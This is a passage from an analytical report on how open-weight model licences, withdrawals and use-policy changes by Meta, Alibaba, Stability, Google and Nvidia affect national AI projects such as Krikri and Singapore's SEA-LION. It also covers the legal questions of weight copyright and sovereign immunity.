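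In the summer of 2024, Meta complained that European regulation was unpredictable. That September, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) introduced the first version of the EU exclusion that Llama 4 also has. It applied to the first Llama models that could read images, though people in the EU could still use products that someone elsewhere had built on them. EU developers could still freely use the text-only models in Llama 3.2, as well as Llama 3.3, which was entirely text-only. Every Llama 4 model handles images, so the exclusion covers the whole family. EU developers already running Llama 3.1 could keep using it but could not upgrade to Llama 4.

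Projects that start from someone else's model generally pass on that model's licence, so a Greek company that downloads Krikri from a Greek public institute also has to comply with Meta's conditions. Of the 50 government-backed language-model projects in the Sovereign AI Index, 43 publish their weights or have announced that they will, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Twenty-six of those 43 use permissive licences and 11 attach restrictions.

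### Muse Spark, closed and then open

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. The model was available on Meta's website and in its app, and selected developers got a private preview of the API, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. It was Meta's first AI model in a year, as *Life After Llama* notes, and it ended a run of flagship models that anyone could download. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported, but he did not tell adopters what licence those models would carry.

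The April decision did not change the licence of any Llama model. It affected only those who had counted on a successor, and they waited four months for a small one, Muse Glimmer, and six for a large one. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, it also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune (2026). It later released them as Muse Spark Open.

*Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) describes the new Muse Model License that came with the large model. Developers who adapt the model or ship it inside their own software pay nothing. They must label their products "Built with Muse Spark Open", and they may not use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta if its gross revenue has passed $20 million over 12 months.

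This hosting clause is much closer to the licence changes Elastic and Redis made than to the old Llama licence. The old threshold of 700 million users affected only a handful of very large companies, while the new one of $20 million in revenue covers almost any national telecom operator or state-owned cloud company that sells access to the model. Kyivstar, which is paying for Ukraine's Gemma derivative, would be well above it. A ministry that runs the model on its own servers for its own staff would probably be unaffected, but if it asked a domestic cloud firm to offer the model to hospitals and small businesses, that firm might have to negotiate with Meta.

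Meta earned money from hosts before it wrote this licence. *Meta agreed to share revenue with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (Adebayo, 2025) describes a document from a copyright case that showed revenue-sharing agreements with companies hosting Llama. The Muse licence seems to turn a private arrangement with selected partners into a condition for every sizeable host.

Some derivatives of the new model already carry its terms. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a version repackaged to run on local machines, also has the Muse licence tag.

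### A newer base model for Krikri

Suppose the Athena Research Center wanted to rebuild Krikri on something newer from Meta. The centre can go on using and improving the present version under the Llama 3.1 licence for as long as it complies. Its choices among later Meta models look like this:

| Later model | Size | Main obstacle for a Greek public institute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion parameters | Much larger, and Meta published only the version already trained as an assistant |
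| Llama 4 | 109 billion and up | EU exclusion |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Retraining on a new family |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Size, and the Muse licence |
| Muse Wonder | Undisclosed | No weights to download |

Llama 3.3 would be the easiest choice legally, since its terms closely follow those of Llama 3.1. But Meta has already trained it as an assistant, and repeating the centre's Greek training on it would risk damaging the skills Meta gave it. The centre might then have to restore those skills.

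The exclusion in Llama 4's licence applies to individuals and companies. A public research centre might argue, perhaps correctly, that it is neither. But Greek companies would still have no right to build on the Greek model it published, which would defeat much of the purpose of publishing it.

Muse Glimmer has the best terms of the five because its licence, Apache 2.0, has no use policy, no rules on naming derivatives and no clause about where the adopter lives. But to switch to it, the centre would have to repeat the Greek training and extend Glimmer's vocabulary, the list of word fragments that the model reads and writes, as it had extended Llama's to cover Greek more efficiently.

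If the centre trained the new model on questions and answers that Llama 3.1 had generated, and published it, the Llama 3.1 licence would require the model's name to begin with "Llama", even though it contained no Llama weights. The centre could avoid this by discarding those examples or regenerating them with another model.

Muse Spark Open is more capable, but its size is the main obstacle to adapting it. Training every weight in a model usually takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the weights and the running records that the training method keeps. Krikri's 8 billion parameters therefore need 128 gigabytes, which fits on two processors with 80 gigabytes each. Glimmer's 30 billion need 480 gigabytes. Muse Spark Open's 816 billion need about 13,000 gigabytes, or more than 160 such processors, not counting the memory needed to process text during training. Adopters can instead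 train a small add-on, which takes far less memory but may not be enough for a language the model handles poorly. Meta's engineers have at least supplied training tools, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces support for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Running the finished model is easier than training it. Meta fitted Muse Spark Open onto two desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, or about 1.25 bytes per parameter, so the copy must have been compressed. Krikri needs 16 gigabytes uncompressed and runs on one graphics card, which a school or small municipality can afford.

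The centre's lawyers would also need to check whether the Muse licence repeats the EU exclusion. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Nebius, a Dutch company, hosts the model. This is only weak evidence for a Greek institute that Meta may have softened on the exclusion, because Meta is also paying Nebius a great deal of money and a large host would have its own agreement anyway.

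I suspect a sensible team would pick Glimmer or leave Meta, because going from 8 billion parameters to 816 billion is a different project.

### What the other Llama-based projects did

The other national models built on Llama also remain under the licence terms of the Llama versions they started from. Some versions of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM were built on Llama 2, though its developers also trained a seven-billion-parameter version from scratch. Chile's Latam-GPT uses Llama 3.1. The developers of Indonesia's Sahabat-AI have published versions built on Llama and Gemma, so they already had a second supplier when Meta closed Muse Spark.

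Taiwan's TAIDE is the clearest case of a project switching base models. After its Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, it released one built on Google's Gemma 3. It did so before Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, so that release cannot be the reason. The timing suggests that adopters compare base models for each new version, on quality and size as well as terms, and that Meta was losing some of these comparisons while it still published everything. Llama's flat count in the Sovereign AI Index is consistent with this but does not prove it.

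### Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax

Alibaba's first Qwen licence, released in August 2023, resembled Meta's. It allowed commercial use, required separate permission above 100 million monthly users, and forbade the use of outputs to improve other language models. Unlike Meta's licence, it did not count users only as of the release date, so a product that passed the threshold years later would then need permission. It required disputes to be settled in the courts of Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters.

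The company then loosened its terms, starting with the smaller models. In June 2024 it put most of the Qwen2 family under Apache 2.0 but kept its own licence for the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters. It licensed Qwen2.5 the same way that September, except that it also reserved a three-billion-parameter model for non-commercial use. Anyone who published a model trained on the outputs of the 72-billion-parameter model had to credit Qwen in the documentation. In April 2025 Alibaba put all the Qwen3 weights it published under Apache 2.0.

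As with Llama, the terms depended as much on the model's size as on the year. The Emirati reasoning model K2-Think builds on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which was under Apache 2.0, so its developers hold a perpetual licence with no user threshold. A team that had chosen the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 would still be under Alibaba's own terms, even though Qwen3 came with better ones.

In 2025 Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of some of its best models, offering Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max only through its own services. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reported in spring 2026 that the company was signalling a more closed approach overall. But it still publishes the weights of strong models. According to Riley's account of the October benchmarks, Qwen3.8 was among the Chinese open models that beat Muse Spark Open at coding.

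Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2.5 is a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. It requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*. Few national services would reach either figure. Recording Law says the code editor Cursor probably passed the threshold when it built a feature on K2.5 without disclosing it, though Moonshot later described Cursor's use as part of an authorised commercial partnership. These terms cover only K2.5, so an adopter of the newer Kimi K3 has to read that model's own licence. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released M1 under Apache 2.0 and M2 under MIT, both in 2025, and neither licence commits it to any terms for later releases.

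Even the permissive releases lack the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included it.

### Why suppliers keep their best models closed

Meta said it withheld Muse Spark's weights for safety reasons. Wang said the company had reviewed the model's biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control capabilities, and that its chemical and biological capabilities crossed Meta's "high risk" threshold before mitigation. Meta's position in April was consistent with that reason, because a downloaded model runs without the filters and monitoring on Meta's servers and so may not be acceptable to release even if it is acceptable as a service.

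The October release is harder to reconcile with it. Muse Spark Open comes from a later version that is presumably at least as capable as the April one. Meta gave it extra safety training, reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured, and said the model met the release thresholds in its framework. Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report. Extra training can make a model refuse more reliably, but an adopter with the weights can undo it. Unless Meta also removed dangerous knowledge, or showed that the refusals are hard to train away, the extra training addresses only part of Wang's concern.

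There is more commercial evidence, though much of it is analysts' opinion. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to give models away because selling access to them was not its business. By 2026 Meta was selling access. *Meta Sparks A Price War* says Meta undercut most rivals with Muse Spark 1.1, which it could subsidise with advertising revenue. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) called the launch a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar AI push. A company under such pressure has an obvious reason not to give its best product to competitors.

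Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the whole sequence to commercial motives. On this account, Meta closed its models to chase Anthropic and OpenAI, then reopened some when the cost of running AI surged and businesses wanted more control. The dates are consistent with this, since Meta released the closed Muse Wonder three days before Muse Spark Open and so was giving away only its second-best model. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, describes Meta as having one model to sell and one to give away, and doubts that it is well placed to sell the first. Patience's reasons are that Meta has no cloud business or enterprise sales force, and that many buyers will find the free model good enough.

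According to Kitson, Wang has given both kinds of reason, saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology because of security and performance. The two explanations predict almost the same behaviour, with the best model closed and an older one open, so the release pattern cannot distinguish between them. The licence offers a little more evidence, because a safety concern would not explain why Meta wants an agreement with hosts once they pass $20 million in revenue.

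Zuckerberg also has a political argument for publishing models. According to Fortune, an essay released with Muse Glimmer argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models were needed to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot. Kitson adds a legal motive, which is that the EU AI Act sets lighter documentation duties for truly open-source models that pose no systemic risk. That could help explain Glimmer's Apache licence, but it poorly explains Muse Spark Open, whose licence forbids whole categories of use.

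Alibaba's motives are less well documented but easier to guess. It owns a large cloud business, so free weights can attract developers who later rent its servers, and keeping its top model closed gives them a reason to rent from Alibaba rather than a competitor. If this is its strategy, Alibaba will keep publishing good models as long as they bring in cloud customers, and a ministry that builds on Qwen depends on a sales strategy it has no say in.

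## Model makers that withdrew a model or rewrote its use policy

Meta and Alibaba applied new terms only to new releases. Other companies have withdrawn models they had already published or changed the rules for using them, usually after a safety problem or a public complaint. Microsoft, Runway and Google each stopped distributing a model through at least one channel. Stability AI, the London company behind much of the Stable Diffusion family of image generators, changed the rules for people who already had its models.

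### WizardLM-2

In April 2024 a research team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models it had made by further training other companies' open-weight models. The team deleted them a few hours later because it had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing that Microsoft requires before a release, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. These tests measure how readily a model produces hateful or abusive text.

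Several people had already downloaded the weights, and they uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media concluded that nobody could now get the model off the internet. Microsoft declined to comment.

OctoAI, a firm that rented out access to open models, had put the largest version online just before the deletion and left it there. It then published *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, which gave users some results for a test the maker had skipped. OctoAI served the model under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and planned to swap in better models under that name as they appeared, so its users could be less sure which model they were using than people who had downloaded the weights.

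OctoAI was probably within its rights. Microsoft had released the largest version under Apache 2.0, the same licence Mistral had used for the Mixtral model it was built on. Microsoft had therefore given up control over the copies before it noticed the missing test.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York company, created Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* reports that the collection included over a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024 the organisation behind LAION-5B released a cleaned-up version. David Thiel, the Stanford researcher who had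 reported the problem, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution.

Runway deleted the model's Hugging Face page that same week. Stanford had called this version the most popular model for generating explicit images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described the deletion as a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, but the timing suggests that the abuse findings played a part.

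The deletion broke software that fetched the model from Runway's address. One user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, thought the problem was a missing licence approval and asked for a reset. Another user explained that Runway's page was gone and pointed to a copy with the same content.

That copy belongs to a community account on Hugging Face for "legacy deprecated" Stable Diffusion models. Its files date from 7 September 2024 at the latest, so it was up within about nine days of the deletion. The page has shown 2.36 million downloads. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) points out that Hugging Face displays a rolling 30-day count, so even after the publisher deleted the model, people and automated systems were still downloading it more than two million times a month. Others also keep copies, including ZXC172, who warns in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*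 that the model is several generations out of date.

If Runway wanted to keep the model away from people making abuse images, deleting it achieved little, because mirrors still held copies. A government that had built something lawful on the model could also have used those mirrors, but a ministry should be wary of taking weights from strangers, who could have altered them. It can protect itself by recording a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, when it first downloads a model, and checking that any later copy produces the same code.

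### Gemma in AI Studio

In the autumn of 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked Google's Gemma model whether she had been accused of rape. The model invented an accusation and supplied links to news articles that did not exist. According to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*, Google announced on 31 October that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models in a browser, "to prevent confusion" but would keep it available through the API. In a post quoted in TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*, Google said that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use the company had never intended.

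In a follow-up letter, published in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), Blackburn correctly pointed out that developers had already built the weights into hundreds of applications and that the removal "does nothing" to stop them. She also told Google to shut down its models until it could control them. Google could shut down Gemini, but not the copies of Gemma on other people's machines.

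According to the letter, Gemma had been downloaded more than 200 million times. Google's *Gemma 4* launch post reports that downloads had passed 400 million by the following April, with over 100,000 variants, so the episode does not seem to have deterred many developers.

Some users of the hosted version of Gemma 3 lost access in 2026, according to the Google developer forum thread *Gemma 3 API not working*. One user reports that the service worked "untill yesterday" and now returns an error that the model does not exist. Others confirm this and add that Gemma 4 still works. The thread gives no official reason, and Google may simply have retired an old model. Anyone who had built a service on the hosted Gemma 3 had to switch models at once or find another host.

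### Stability AI's editable rules

Stability released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024 under a more restrictive licence than its predecessors had. Five days later Civitai, the main site for sharing Stable Diffusion derivatives, banned the new model and any model trained on images it had produced. Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, feared that the licence gave Stability too much power over derivatives. Stability was short of money and had lost its chief executive in March, and Maier worried that someone might buy the rights and demand fees or make people take their models down.

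Users lost little by boycotting the new model, because it was bad at drawing human bodies and the older ones still worked. Civitai, Invoke (an image-generation company) and the creator of ComfyUI (a popular interface) also launched an Open Model Initiative to develop openly licensed alternatives. 404 Media described the initiative at the time as mostly a chat server. The group would have had to pay for training a model, whereas OpenTofu's founders could start from Terraform's source code.

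Stability gave way within weeks. In Stability AI's *License Update* it acknowledged the confusion, made the model free for anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue, and promised never to ask users who followed the rules to delete their derivatives. The licence itself, published by Stability AI (2024) on 5 July, is less reassuring:

- The grant is "revocable", and an adopter whose licence ends must delete its derivatives too.
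- The licence ends on the day the adopter's annual revenue passes $1 million, even if none of that revenue has anything to do with the model. The adopter must then ask for a paid licence, which Stability can refuse.
- A model trained on Stability's outputs counts as a derivative, which was one of Maier's original complaints.
- The adopter must follow a use policy on Stability's website "as may be updated from time to time".

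Civitai must have dropped its ban at some point, because a year later its image generator offered Stable Diffusion 3.

Stability AI used its power to edit its use policy in 2025. From 31 July, its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) banned sexually explicit content, including "content relating to sexual intercourse", even for people who run the weights on their own machines. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that websites and public computer rooms have long had use policies, with uneven enforcement. In a model licence, however, an edit can change what people may do with files they already have. Read literally, the new policy could have put a health ministry that made sex-education drawings with Stable Diffusion 3.5 in breach overnight, even if the ministry had changed nothing. The 2024 promise would not have helped, since it excluded anyone who clearly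 violated the policy.

To comply with Stability AI's changed use policy, Civitai stopped offering Stability's newer models in its generator on 30 July and removed fewer than 6,000 images, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). It also took 563 derivatives out of the generator but left them available for download. Users could therefore still make the forbidden images on their own computers, where Stability could not see them.

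The change did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5 or its successor SDXL, which were much more popular on Civitai. Their licences also forbid certain uses, but the list is in an attachment to the licence, so Stability could not add to it by editing a web page. A ministry's lawyers can review a fixed list once, but they would have to keep checking one on a web page for as long as the model is in service.

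### Permission that a supplier can take back

Apache 2.0 best protects an adopter against a supplier's later decisions, because its copyright grant is irrevocable and it has no use policy. An adopter that sues over patents in the model loses its patent licence, but this rarely matters to a ministry. The much shorter MIT licence, which DeepSeek and several other Chinese suppliers use, grants permission "free of charge, to any person obtaining a copy" but has no terms on how long the permission lasts or whether the supplier can withdraw it. Lawyers occasionally argue that a supplier could revoke it, but that would be hard to do against a government that had spent millions relying on it, and programmers have treated MIT-licensed code as permanently free for decades.

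Google applies the older Gemma terms to every copy "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", so they are meant to cover copies from mirror sites. The terms also count a model as a derivative if someone trained it on Gemma's outputs to make it perform like Gemma. Anyone who passes Gemma on must bind the next user to the same restrictions. The terms give Google the right to restrict use remotely, but a weights file contains no program that could contact Google, so Google could use this right only where it or a cooperating host controls the computer.

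On 2 April 2026 Google stopped applying its earlier Gemma terms to new models and released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026). The earlier terms still cover older versions. If Kyivstar's engineers built Ukraine's model on Gemma 3, it stays under those terms until they rebuild it on Gemma 4.

### Nvidia's guardrail clause

Nvidia also publishes models, and for a while its licence had an unusually direct rule about safeguards. NVIDIA (2024) did not mention safeguards in its first Open Model License. In the April version, NVIDIA (2025) added that an adopter's rights "automatically terminate" if the adopter bypasses a safety guardrail or makes it less effective. By October, NVIDIA (2025) had softened the rule to let adopters remove a guardrail if they put in "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". In December, NVIDIA (2025) left the rule out of a new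 licence for its Nemotron language models, and NVIDIA (2026) also left it out of a new general licence.

| Version | If the adopter weakens a guardrail | Can Nvidia change the terms later? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | No rule | Yes, to comply with the law |
| April 2025 | Rights end | Yes, to comply with the law |
| October 2025 | Rights end unless a similar guardrail replaces it | Yes, to comply with the law |
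| December 2025 (Nemotron) | No rule | No, the grant is irrevocable |
| April 2026 | No rule | No, the grant is irrevocable |

The April 2025 wording must have been much broader than Nvidia wanted. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) points out that further training can weaken a model's refusals by accident. A ministry that trained an Nvidia model only on newspapers and statutes could therefore have lost its licence without intending to remove any safeguards. The October version solved part of this problem but left adopters to guess what "substantially similar" meant for, for example, a court translation service that has to handle descriptions of violent crime.

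The first three versions of the licence allowed Nvidia to update it "to comply with legal and regulatory requirements at any time", and the adopter had to accept the update or stop using the model. A new American rule could therefore have affected copies in other countries through the licence, without the American government having to deal with those countries.

Nvidia seems to have applied the looser terms to at least one model after releasing it. In a forum post titled *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, __JockY__ welcomes the end of what they call "rug pull clauses" and links to the change logs. Nvidia now lists that model under the Nemotron licence. It has since moved its newest models to OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models, and says it did not retroactively relicense the earlier ones.

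The terms can also depend on where an adopter gets the file. GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has an MIT licence. Nvidia also offers the model, but its *GLM-5.3 Flash* page puts downloads under Nvidia's own agreement and lists the MIT licence as "additional information". Nvidia's agreement ends if the adopter sues anyone for copyright or patent infringement over the model. The MIT licence has no such condition, so a state that might sue to protect its national library's works would do better to download the model from Z.ai.

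### Does anyone own the weights?

A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. Henderson and Lemley argue that model makers probably own very little of what they license. American copyright protects human expression and excludes procedures and methods of operation. An automatic process sets the weights, so a court could easily regard them as purely functional. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, similarly describes weights as "neither expressive works nor discrete inventions". If that is right, an adopter that ignores the licence does not infringe copyright by copying the weights.

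A supplier could reply that its engineers chose the data and designed the training, and that copyright can protect a creative selection. This argument is reasonable for the dataset but weaker for the weights, since no engineer chose any particular number. The supplier would have a stronger copyright claim over the program code that comes with the weights, but Henderson and Lemley note that an adopter with the weights can usually rewrite the code needed to run them without much trouble.

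Recent rulings have not settled whether a supplier owns its weights. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held, in Thaler v. Perlmutter, that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. That case concerned a picture, and a supplier would argue that its engineers are the authors and the training process is their tool. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store the photographs used in training, while a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so reproduced them. Neither court had to decide who owns the weights. The Munich ruling does suggest that a songwriter could sue an adopter for holding a copy of the model, a risk that no supplier's licence can remove.

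Copyright is also territorial. If a ministry copies weights onto servers in its own country, that country's law decides whether the copying is infringement, and the answer may differ from the one under American law.

### People who never dealt with the supplier

Without copyright, the supplier has to rely on contract, and a contract binds only the people who made it. Someone who clicks "I accept" on Meta's or Google's website has probably made one, but someone who downloads the same file from a third-party mirror may never have seen the terms. Google requires each distributor to pass the terms on, but this stops working once one of them doesn't. Henderson and Lemley conclude that terms of service bind, at most, the parties who deal with the AI company.

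American courts differ on whether a company can use a contract to restrict the copying of something it does not own, even when the other party agreed to the terms. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the terms on a CD of telephone listings, although nobody can copyright a telephone listing. Genius, a website that displays song lyrics it does not own, sued Google for copying them in breach of its terms. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim, holding that copyright law barred it. Model suppliers would benefit from the first ruling and adopters from the second. Henderson and Lemley think bans on using a model to build a competitor are probably harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses, because they also raise problems under competition law.

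An edited use policy may also fail to bind adopters who were never told about the change. In 2007 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the phone company Talk America could not bind a customer to new terms merely by posting them on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking. Stability is in a somewhat better position because its licence asks adopters to accept future updates in advance. But it would still have to explain how a ministry that downloaded a model once and never returned to the site should have known about the edit.

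By early 2025, model makers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms, according to Henderson and Lemley. No model maker had sued anyone for making abusive images with Stable Diffusion, even though the model's licence bans such images. When San Francisco's city attorney sued websites that used modified open models to make fake nude pictures, the case was based on California's consumer-protection law, not on any model licence. Model makers have had more success with the platforms that host files. In March 2023, for example, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading the leaked Llama weights.

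Licence terms can influence careful people even when it is unclear whether a court would enforce them. A government lawyer, for example, will usually advise a ministry to follow them anyway. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Henderson and Lemley prefer that legislatures ban harmful uses directly, though they accept that weak licences leave suppliers with fewer tools against misuse.

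California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden labels in AI-generated content and to make it a licence condition that licensees keep this capability. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. It isn't obvious how a provider could revoke a licence it had issued as irrevocable, or how California would make a ministry in another country comply.

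### Suing a foreign state

American courts cannot hear a case against a foreign state unless the case falls under an exception in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The most promising exception for a supplier covers commercial activity. In a 1992 case about Argentine bonds, the Supreme Court held that an act is commercial if private parties do the same kind of thing, whatever the state's purpose. Companies routinely download models and accept licences, so the exception would probably cover a ministry that does the same to run a public service.

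The supplier would also need a link to the United States, such as an act or a direct effect there. A free model running on a server abroad has little effect in California, though an unpaid licence fee might count. The supplier could argue instead that the ministry waived its immunity by accepting a clause that sends disputes to California, but courts are reluctant to infer a waiver. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court removed another obstacle in a dispute between investors and Antrix, an Indian state company. It held that the Act does not also require a plaintiff to show that the foreign state has substantial contacts with the United States. China has had a comparable law since January 2024, with its own exception for commercial activity. That law could matter to adopters of the early Qwen models whose licence sends disputes to the courts of Hangzhou.

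A supplier that won a lawsuit against a foreign state could generally collect in the United States only by seizing property that the state uses there for business, which excludes embassies and most of what a digital ministry owns. Private partners such as Kyivstar have no such immunity. Because Kyivstar's shares are listed on Nasdaq, it has much more to lose in an American court than the Ukrainian ministry that will receive its model.

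## Singapore and South Korea: changing the base model or training from scratch

A supplier's licence matters less to a government that can switch to another base model or train its own. Singapore's national model, SEA-LION, has used base models from five suppliers since 2024. South Korea is running a competition that pays companies to train their own models, and it removed one of the strongest contestants for using a component made by Alibaba.

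AI Singapore, a national programme hosted by the National University of Singapore, develops SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) with public money. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, puts the combined budget for SEA-LION and a second national model, MERaLiON, at S$70 million, and says SEA-LION isn't meant to compete with frontier models.

### Five suppliers in just over two years

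| Version | Date | Base model | Training by AI Singapore and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | December 2023 | None | 1 trillion tokens, from scratch |
| v2 | Mid-2024 | Llama 3 | 48 billion tokens |
| v3 | Late 2024 | Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | 200 billion tokens |
| v4 | August 2025 | Gemma 3 | About 500 billion tokens |
| v4 | November 2025 | Qwen3 | About 100 billion tokens |
| v4 | February 2026 | Apertus (Switzerland) | 6.4 million instruction examples |
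| v4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6 | Instruction training only |
| v4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) | 150 billion tokens (30B model), 33.5 billion (120B model) |

A token is a word or part of a word. *OpenSeal* (2026) gives the figures for the Gemma 3 version and the first Qwen version, and *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026) gives the figure for Apertus.

AI Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION from scratch partly because it wanted a model that people could use without copyright risk, and Meta had not disclosed the data behind Llama 2, according to Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained*. It also wanted more Southeast Asian content, which made up 13 percent of SEA-LION's training data, compared with 0.5 percent of Llama 2's.

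By August 2024, AI Singapore had moved to Llama 3. Meta had not published that model's training data either, so the copyright worry had evidently become less important. AI Singapore (2024) explained that further training of good open models "might be more sustainable over the longer run". Leslie Teo, who runs its AI products, later gave cost as a reason, according to SCB 10X's *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products* (2025).

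Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SEA-LION* that the team preferred Gemma 2 for the third version because it did best on multilingual tests. The team also trained Llama 3.1 to show that the method worked on a weaker base. In Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, William Tjhi, AI Singapore's head of artificial intelligence, also praises Gemma's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The page is a supplier's promotional material, but AI Singapore's later trouble with Nvidia's tokenizer supports his view.

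The Qwen version got the most attention abroad. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presents it as a move from an American supplier to a Chinese one, but leaves out the Gemma versions. *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-IT* (2025) had come out three months before the Qwen version. Qwen3 was an attractive base because Alibaba had trained it on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba Cloud announced that the Qwen version ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on AI Singapore's regional test.

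The release date of this version also affects how to read the Sovereign AI Index. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists only one Qwen project from before 2025, SEA-LION, which it dates to the project's launch in 2023. The first SEA-LION model built on Qwen appeared in 2025.

None of these explanations includes a licence change or a fear of being cut off. In Thian's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira, AI Singapore's head of partnerships, speaks of a "multi-architectural strategy", and Teo advises organisations to diversify and to keep critical data under their own control. But quality and cost seem to have driven the individual choices, with independence from any one supplier a welcome side effect.

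Changing the base model changed what SEA-LION's users may do. The Llama 3.1 versions carry Meta's licence on their download pages, although Ng and colleagues describe the release as MIT-licensed. The Gemma 3 version carries Google's licence. The Apertus and Qwen3.6 versions are under the MIT licence, so a ministry that picks one of them does not have to follow a use policy.

### Scores by language

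AI Singapore measures its models with SEA-HELM, a set of tests it built with native speakers. The table gives scores before and after AI Singapore's own training. The Llama and Gemma columns cover language understanding, generation and reasoning, and their scores can be compared with each other. The Nemotron scores cannot be compared with them because they come from an expanded 2026 edition that also covers skills such as cultural knowledge and safety.

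| Language | Llama 3.1, 8B | Gemma 2, 9B | Nemotron 3 Super, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 51.5 → 60.5 | 64.0 → 66.3 | 70.8 → 73.1 |
| Vietnamese | 51.3 → 61.5 | 59.9 → 64.9 | 55.3 → 70.4 |
| Thai | 45.3 → 55.9 | 57.2 → 59.2 | 56.6 → 68.7 |
| Tamil | 15.4 → 43.6 | 52.3 → 58.8 | 21.8 → 56.4 |
| Malay | not tested | not tested | 68.7 → 73.3 |
| Filipino | not tested | not tested | 66.9 → 71.0 |
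| Burmese | not tested | not tested | 5.0 → 31.4 |

Google's Gemma 2 assistant, with no Singaporean training, beat the finished Llama derivative in Indonesian, Thai and Tamil. In those languages, choosing a better base model improved results more than training a worse one on another 200 billion tokens. This is a strong reason to remain able to switch base models.

Switching base models can also bring back old problems with regional languages. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that Nvidia's tokenizer splits Tamil (one of Singapore's four official languages), Khmer and Lao into about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's previous tokenizer. The model can therefore handle less text at once in these languages and takes longer to process it. AI Singapore suspects that it also learns less from each document. The team could have extended the tokenizer's vocabulary, as the Greek developers of Krikri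 did, but left that for later because it would have meant changing parts of the model that Nvidia had already trained.

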